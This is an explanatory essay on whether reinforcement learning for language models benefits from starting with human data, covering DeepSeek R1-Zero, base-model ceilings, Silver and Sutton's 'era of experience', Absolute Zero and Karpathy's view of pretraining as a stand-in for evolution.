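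A few thousand examples closed most of the gap between the base model's 15.6 per cent on AIME and R1-Zero's score, but only because R1-Zero had already produced the solutions. The final R1 was better than R1-Zero at programming and following instructions. The two were about equal on AIME, where their scores differed by 1.9 points, less than one of the 30 problems. R1 remained clearly worse than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions.

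The human style may have caused some of that loss, but R1 also differed from R1-Zero in other ways. DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance, and later trained it on many general tasks. A fairer test of DeepSeek's hypothesis would compare R1-Zero with a model trained the same way except that it imitated human solutions before reinforcement learning.

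### Do worked solutions help later reinforcement learning?

Other researchers have run similar comparisons on smaller models and different tasks. Fine-tuning helps most when the examples teach something the base model lacks. In *Vela* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model on user behaviour data, then applied the same reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model and the original. On both tests, the original ended below the level the fine-tuned model had reached before reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuned model improved further. User behaviour is probably hard to discover by trial and error, so these tasks may favour starting from human data more than mathematics does.

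Examples of reasoning also matter more when supervision is weak. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested Llama models with very few training problems, with partly wrong rewards, and with rewards for agreeing with the model's own most common answer. The models learned substantially only if they had first been fine-tuned to imitate explicit reasoning, rather than just final answers.

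Too much imitation can do harm, as in the earlier experiment where a model ended up worse after 32 passes through its examples than after two. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) found a similar effect at a smaller scale with programs that learn to navigate computer screens. The researchers fine-tuned the programs for one to five passes before reinforcement learning. The program fine-tuned for one pass earned lower rewards at first but the highest rewards by the end.

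However, a model that gains less from reinforcement learning does not always end up worse. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning added less after longer fine-tuning, but that models with a stronger start still tended to finish ahead. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning began to work much better once about 2,000 steps of fine-tuning had taught the model the basic skills. Another 2,000 steps made little difference, even though the model had nearly memorised its examples by then.

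The usual explanation for the harm is that imitation makes a model overconfident. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) supports this with a gentler fine-tuning method that leaves more variety in the model's answers. A model trained this way improved slowly at the start of reinforcement learning but eventually overtook one given standard fine-tuning. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that fine-tuning first can work less well than applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. In its own experiments, fine-tuning first beat methods that mix the two, provided that the fine-tuning preserved exploration. So the harm seems to come largely from how engineers use the examples, and they can reduce it.

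In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on human solutions to problems it had failed in all 128 tries. After many passes, the model had memorised the solutions and explored little afterwards. When the researchers stopped training early, it could not write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

Using the same solutions as hints worked better. For each problem, the researchers looked for the shortest opening of a human solution from which the model could reach the right answer at least once. They showed the model this opening and rewarded it for completing the solution correctly, but never trained it to produce the opening itself. Half of the training problems came without a hint. The model solved about 10 per cent more of the hard problems than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and what it learned carried over to problems without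 hints.

A further test suggests why the skill carried over. Qu and colleagues told the model to continue from the hint without repeating or rephrasing any of it. This improved its performance with hints but worsened its performance without them. Normally, the model restated the hint's ideas in its own words, which probably helped it learn to reach similar intermediate points without help.

Using human solutions as hints resembles Lanier and colleagues' proposal to have a game program start from positions in human games. The same data can therefore help exploration when it provides starting positions, but harm it when a model is trained to imitate it.

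### Checking and backtracking as a scaffold

Some base models improve much more than others under the same reinforcement learning, partly because of how they approach problems before that training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of training, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

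Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that these behaviors explained why Qwen improved more with training, so they briefly fine-tuned Llama on examples that contained them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

Llama did as well with examples that showed good habits but all reached wrong answers as it did with correct ones. When the examples contained meaningless placeholder text of the same length, Llama's score stayed at about 30 to 35 per cent. The extra length alone did not help, so Llama had evidently learned a way of searching for solutions.

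In a separate experiment, the team continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text that another model had selected for these habits and rewritten. Llama again reached about Qwen's level. An equal amount of mathematical text without the habits helped little. Checking and backtracking are uncommon even in collections of mathematical web pages, so a base model may see few examples of them in ordinary pretraining.

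This is good evidence for the scaffold claim, because the team changed the starting policy and kept the reinforcement learning the same. Checking and backtracking also let a model recover from a bad first idea, which is part of what tree search did for AlphaGo Zero. Some evidence suggests that a model can later stop using the human form of these habits. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing out remarks about whether a result was too high or too low, and instead tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

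But the evidence comes from small models on one puzzle, and Claude, another language model, wrote the fine-tuning examples. It shows that the habits help a model learn, not that they must come from people. R1-Zero checked its work more and more without fine-tuning on such examples, though it may have learned the habit in pretraining. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that trace this reflection to the base model.

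### Does the base model set a ceiling?

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a base model can already do, the base model might also limit what training can add. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving base models and their trained versions many tries at each problem. If reinforcement learning enables a model to solve new problems, the trained version should stay ahead however many tries both get.

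They found the opposite. The table shows one of their training runs, which started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and was tested on mathematics problems outside its training set.

| Steps of reinforcement learning | Solved on an average try | Solved at least once in 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

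The trained model became almost three times as reliable, but it solved fewer problems in total. In another test, the base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

These results don't seem to come from lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest mathematics problems it had solved and found sound reasoning for most of them. The programs also had to pass a set of tests, which is nearly impossible to do by guessing.

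Yue and colleagues call the pretrained prior a double-edged sword. It makes exploration possible, because the model can write sensible answers from the start. But the model also draws its training attempts from this prior, and most attempts that stray far from it are nonsense and receive no reward. Training therefore favours solutions that the base model was already fairly likely to write.

Imitation did expand what a model could solve in these tests. A model that had imitated R1's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries. This is the opposite of the usual reading of the Go results, in which imitation limits a model and reinforcement learning takes it past that limit. But the teacher was a stronger model, so the result is weak evidence about imitating people.

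The experiments do not establish a hard limit. The run in the table lasted 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would let a model surpass its base model. Coverage improved slightly when they raised the number of attempts per question during training from 8 to 32. Their main tests also used base models that could already solve many of the problems with enough tries, which left little room to show new abilities.

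Later studies have found gains under other conditions. Nguyen and colleagues describe one line of work in which longer training expanded coverage on unfamiliar, artificially generated tasks, and another in which a model developed new strategies on extremely hard ones. Forgetting may hide such gains on familiar tasks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. So the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found seems to depend on the task and the training, and starting from human text does not make it inevitable.

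A model can also reach new results by becoming more reliable at things it already does. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, and the base model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion tries, so the problem would almost certainly appear unsolvable in a test with 256 or even 1,000 tries. If training on shorter problems raised the reliability of each step to 99 per cent, the model would complete the proof on about 13 per cent of tries. On the shorter problems, the same training might look like only sharpening.

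### New mathematics from a human start

Mathematical proofs from late 2026 show that starting from human text does not strictly limit language models to what humans already know. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have settled questions that people had worked on for decades, including one whose answer many experts did not expect.

That question concerns how quickly a computer can multiply two large square tables of numbers, called matrices. The standard method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, so its exponent is 3. No method can have an exponent below 2, as Quanta Magazine (2024) explains. Researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.37 and hoped to reach 2, the goal described in Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021). IFLScience reports that most experts expected to reach it eventually.

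OpenAI's model proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier reported in November 2026 in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. A faster method, which OpenAI published in October and outside researchers have since proved again, lowered the exponent to 2.25. A proof in November showed that no method can do better, and it came with a formal version of the result for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices would take about 55,000 operations with an exponent of 2.37, about 32,000 with 2.25, and 10,000 with 2.

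The faster method counts as a superhuman strategy, since people had not found it. The November proof also contradicted the common expert opinion that the exponent would turn out to be 2. The model's pretraining data probably included that opinion, but the model still proved otherwise.

In the same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem, open since the late 1970s, concerns two quantities calculated from a matrix, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas look almost the same, and there are fast ways to calculate the determinant. The models proved that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the matrix's size. Both proofs have Lean versions.

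*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the website Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how Anthropic's model Claude settled that problem in December. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. Operators act on infinite-dimensional spaces much as matrices act on finite-dimensional ones. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

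These proofs are compatible with what Yue and colleagues found, because the limit they proposed was the base model's ability, not human knowledge. A base model can give some probability to an argument that nobody has written, especially if the argument combines methods from different fields. Reinforcement learning or a long search could then make the argument much easier to find.

We can't tell from the proofs whether starting from human text was the best approach, because nobody has trained a comparable model without it. Such a model might have found the same results sooner, later or not at all, or it might have found different ones. People chose all three of these problems and defined the concepts in them, so a system that had never read human mathematics might have had little reason to work on the same problems.

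## Proposals to learn without human data

Some prominent researchers want general systems to learn without human text, though no system trained that way can do advanced mathematics. These researchers include David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Their opponents think human text is the only practical place to start.

### The "era of experience"

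Silver and Hassabis wrote in 2017 that human knowledge no longer limited AlphaGo Zero, and they hoped to extend the method to "other structured problems", such as protein folding. Scientific American's *AI versus AI* quotes both their announcement and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who expected the approach to fail in robotics and language understanding, which lack a clear objective.

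Eight years later, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, made a much broader argument:

1. Developers have already used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon will.
2. Human data can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet.
3. A system that keeps improving needs data that improves with it. A fixed method of generating examples falls behind, but an agent's own experience changes as the agent gets better.
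4. If experts score a plan before anyone tries it, the system can't discover plans that the experts undervalue. Rewards should therefore come from results.
5. Agents can already operate computers, and reinforcement learning already works on some open-ended reasoning problems, so the change can begin now.

Silver and Sutton conclude that agents should learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting years, not from short conversations. They argue that agents should act on the world directly and that measured results should determine the agents' rewards. In their view, agents should plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, using whatever form of reasoning works best, which they think is unlikely to be human language.

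The point about expert scoring is convincing, but it concerns rewards rather than starting points. A program that started from random weights would face the same limit if experts scored its plans in advance. A language model can avoid this limit when a proof checker scores its answers. People can also supply the reward, as long as they judge results. Silver and Sutton give the example of a person who reports whether a cake tasted good, rather than an expert who judges the recipe.

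They also write that reinforcement learning centred on human data has kept agents from going beyond existing human knowledge. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 count against this, at least where it concerns starting from human text, because the models that wrote them were first trained on human text.

They also argue that a system trained on human reasoning inherits human mistakes. An agent trained on the ideas of 1,000 years ago might explain physical events in religious terms, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might use Newtonian mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. But the physicists who went beyond Newton had studied Newton first, so the example supports experimenting more than it supports starting without human data.

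Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn "predominantly" from experience, but they don't argue for removing human data entirely. One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton suggest that a little human data may make a lot of independent learning possible.

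### Sutton's objection to a human start

Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods using growing computing power eventually prove most effective, by a large margin. Language models use enormous computing power but also enormous amounts of human knowledge, so it is unclear whether they follow or violate this lesson.

In the interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why a language model couldn't provide a good prior for later learning from experience. Sutton replied that prior knowledge has to be an initial belief that can turn out to be true or false. He argued that a model that only predicts text has no goal, so nothing makes one response better than another.

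This is a reasonable objection to pretraining alone, but a later reward for correct answers supplies the missing standard. Patel made this point using the example of olympiad mathematics. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves.

Sutton also conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers become attached to the approach that uses human knowledge, and then lose to people with more scalable methods. If so, starting from human data could lead a field to neglect better methods even if it harmed no particular program, and experiments that compare two starting policies would not detect this effect.

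Sutton restated the position in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast about Oak Lab, the company he and Javed founded. He said there was "nothing wrong with prior knowledge". Javed accepted any amount of pretraining, provided the model's weights keep changing once people are using it. He would still train a new model rather than update an existing one, because their method has to learn during training how quickly each weight should change.

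Sutton expects future agents to start as copies of earlier agents and continue learning from there, so he accepts giving agents a head start. He objects to relying on people for it, and to systems that stop learning afterwards.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, takes a stricter position. Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, on behalf of Sequoia, an investor, that the company wants to build a "superlearner" that learns without pretraining or imitation, only from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". It would start with elementary motor skills and eventually rediscover language, science and mathematics before going beyond them.

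In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided "an amazing shortcut", and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. Patel had already answered a similar comparison on the Dwarkesh Podcast, pointing out that fossil fuels were not a dead end for civilisation just because they would run out. He expects language models trained on human data to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors that follow Sutton's ideas.

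According to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026), Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. In September it hired six people with the title of cofounder. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, had worked with Silver on AlphaStar. They know how hard it is to learn without human data, since AlphaStar's agent barely learned to play without it.

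Constantin (2026) reported in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it* that the company still had no product in September. No research results from it had appeared in the news by early December. The funding shows that investors find the idea promising, but there is no public evidence yet that it works.

Ineffable's plan also conflicts with Sutton's current view, although Sutton and Silver wrote their 2025 argument together. Constantin describes agents that learn inside simulated worlds, but Sutton and Javed think people should not build the simulators. They hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or program, so a simulator contains only the small part its designers understood. They want each agent to learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience. If they are right, a system could train without human data and still be limited by what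 people knew when they built its simulator.

Agents that invent a language among themselves have no reason to invent English, so people would need another way to instruct them and understand what they found. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data may make systems harder to interpret.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment with a similar name, removes much less human data. It trained a language model on problems that the model set for itself. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had learned without worked solutions, but it still needed a supply of problems with known answers, which *Absolute Zero* also removes.

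A single model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a programming problem, and a code executor runs programs to check that the problem is valid. As the solver, it tries to answer the problem, and the executor checks the result. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer for problems of the right difficulty.

Difficulty matters because, as with GRPO, a model learns little from problems it always or never solves. A proposer that keeps adjusting the difficulty plays the same role for the solver as an equally strong opponent does in self-play.

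Zhao and colleagues report that their model performed better overall in coding and mathematics than earlier models of this kind that had trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need such problems in the last stage of training.

*Absolute Zero* started from Qwen-2.5-7B, a pretrained model, according to a summary of the paper by Notes by Lex, so it is not evidence that a model can do without human text. The "zero" refers to the data added after pretraining. People also designed the programming language, the checks and the rewards. With random weights, the proposer would almost never write a program that runs, so neither the proposer nor the solver would receive any reward to learn from.

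### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, thinks that a system with billions of parameters needs something to start from. His *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) responds to Sutton's argument that animals learn from experience without examples of correct behaviour. Karpathy agrees that animals don't learn by copying labelled actions, but denies that they start from scratch. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it couldn't do if it had to begin by twitching its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning program does.

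On this account, evolution did most of the zebra's training before it was born. Developers can't repeat evolution, but they can pretrain a network on an enormous amount of text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". Pretraining gives the network enough structure for reinforcement learning to begin.

In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy also recalls working on an early OpenAI project in which an agent tried to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random typing and clicking earned rewards too rarely for the agent to learn. Developers now train such agents on top of language models. His recollection is not a controlled comparison, but it fits what Baker and colleagues found in Minecraft.

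Patel replied that evolution passes on a way of learning rather than knowledge. Patel put human DNA at about three gigabytes, too little to specify every connection in a brain. If a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, that is less than a thousandth of a bit per connection. Pretraining, by contrast, sets every weight in a network and teaches it many facts.

Karpathy, who defends pretraining, partly accepted this. He said pretraining gives a network knowledge and separately develops general abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt. He thinks the knowledge probably holds networks back, because they rely on it too much and struggle with anything unlike the text they trained on. He would like to remove much of it and keep the abilities, which he calls the "cognitive core". Nobody has yet shown how to separate the knowledge from the abilities cleanly.

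Evolution can also support the opposite conclusion. EQT Ventures, another investor in Ineffable, points out in *On a mission to make first contact with superintelligence* that evolution had no earlier intelligence to imitate. This is a fair argument that intelligence can arise without demonstrations. But evolution took billions of years, so it is weak evidence that a company could feasibly repeat the process.

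Human culture gives another reason to keep human data. Patel asked Sutton about the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders before it can improve on them. Sutton agreed, but called this a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. That may be true of movement and perception, but it is less convincing for science. Javed himself said that breakthroughs come from people who first absorb existing knowledge and then build new ideas from experience.

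### AlphaGo Zero as a precedent

Sutton told Patel that AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by learning from experience without human knowledge. Huang and Lin similarly say that removing human data raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000. But AlphaGo Master, which started from human games, had already made more than three quarters of that gain. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that human games were unnecessary in Go, but it is much weaker evidence that they were harmful.

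Karpathy rejects the precedent for a different reason, calling Go essentially "a harder version of tic tac toe". Whether that is fair depends on which features of Go a proposal needs. AlphaGo Zero had exact rules, games that were fast and took little compute, and a clear winner. It also played opponents of its own strength, so even its first random games had winners. The table is a rough comparison.

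| Setting | Exact rules | Fast, cheap tries | Clear result | Can a beginner succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, by self-play | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programming problems, in Absolute Zero | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably only after pretraining |
| Formal proofs, in AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps on very easy theorems |
| Simulated worlds, at Ineffable | Only for the simulation | Probably | If designers define one | Depends on the design |
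| Physical world, in the "era of experience" | No | No | Sometimes | At simple skills |

Karpathy's dismissal is therefore too broad for programming and formal mathematics, which share most of these features. They lack an easy starting point, however, and both AlphaProof and Absolute Zero used human data to overcome this difficulty.

The physical world is much less like Go because trials can take far longer. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. If each physical trial took an hour, one robot would need about 560 years to complete as many, and a thousand robots would need about seven months. Adding robots doesn't shorten the wait for each result. Silver and Sutton mention that drug trials can't finish overnight. They count this as a possible safety benefit because it could slow AI self-improvement, but it would slow ordinary learning just as much.

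Rewards are also harder to define outside games. Silver and Sutton propose a network that combines measurements into a reward based on what the user wants. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback about the user's satisfaction would then correct the combination over time. This could work without demonstrations, but training would again include human feedback.

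A program may not need to know the exact rules in advance. DreamerV3 learned its own model of Minecraft and practised inside it. Sutton nevertheless said that the field had no real examples of learning a model and then planning with it, though he expected someone to find a counterexample. Javed narrowed the claim to models that use abstractions the agent has discovered itself. Such abstractions would let an agent plan a flight between cities without predicting every second of the journey.

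A good simulator can supply several of Go's advantages, which makes Ineffable's approach more practical than learning only in the physical world. In the Oak Lab podcast, Sonya Huang gave the example of self-driving companies that train mainly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads. Javed replied that engineers build those simulators, compare them with reality and fix them when they are wrong. A Go simulator doesn't need to be checked against reality in this way because the rules define the game completely.
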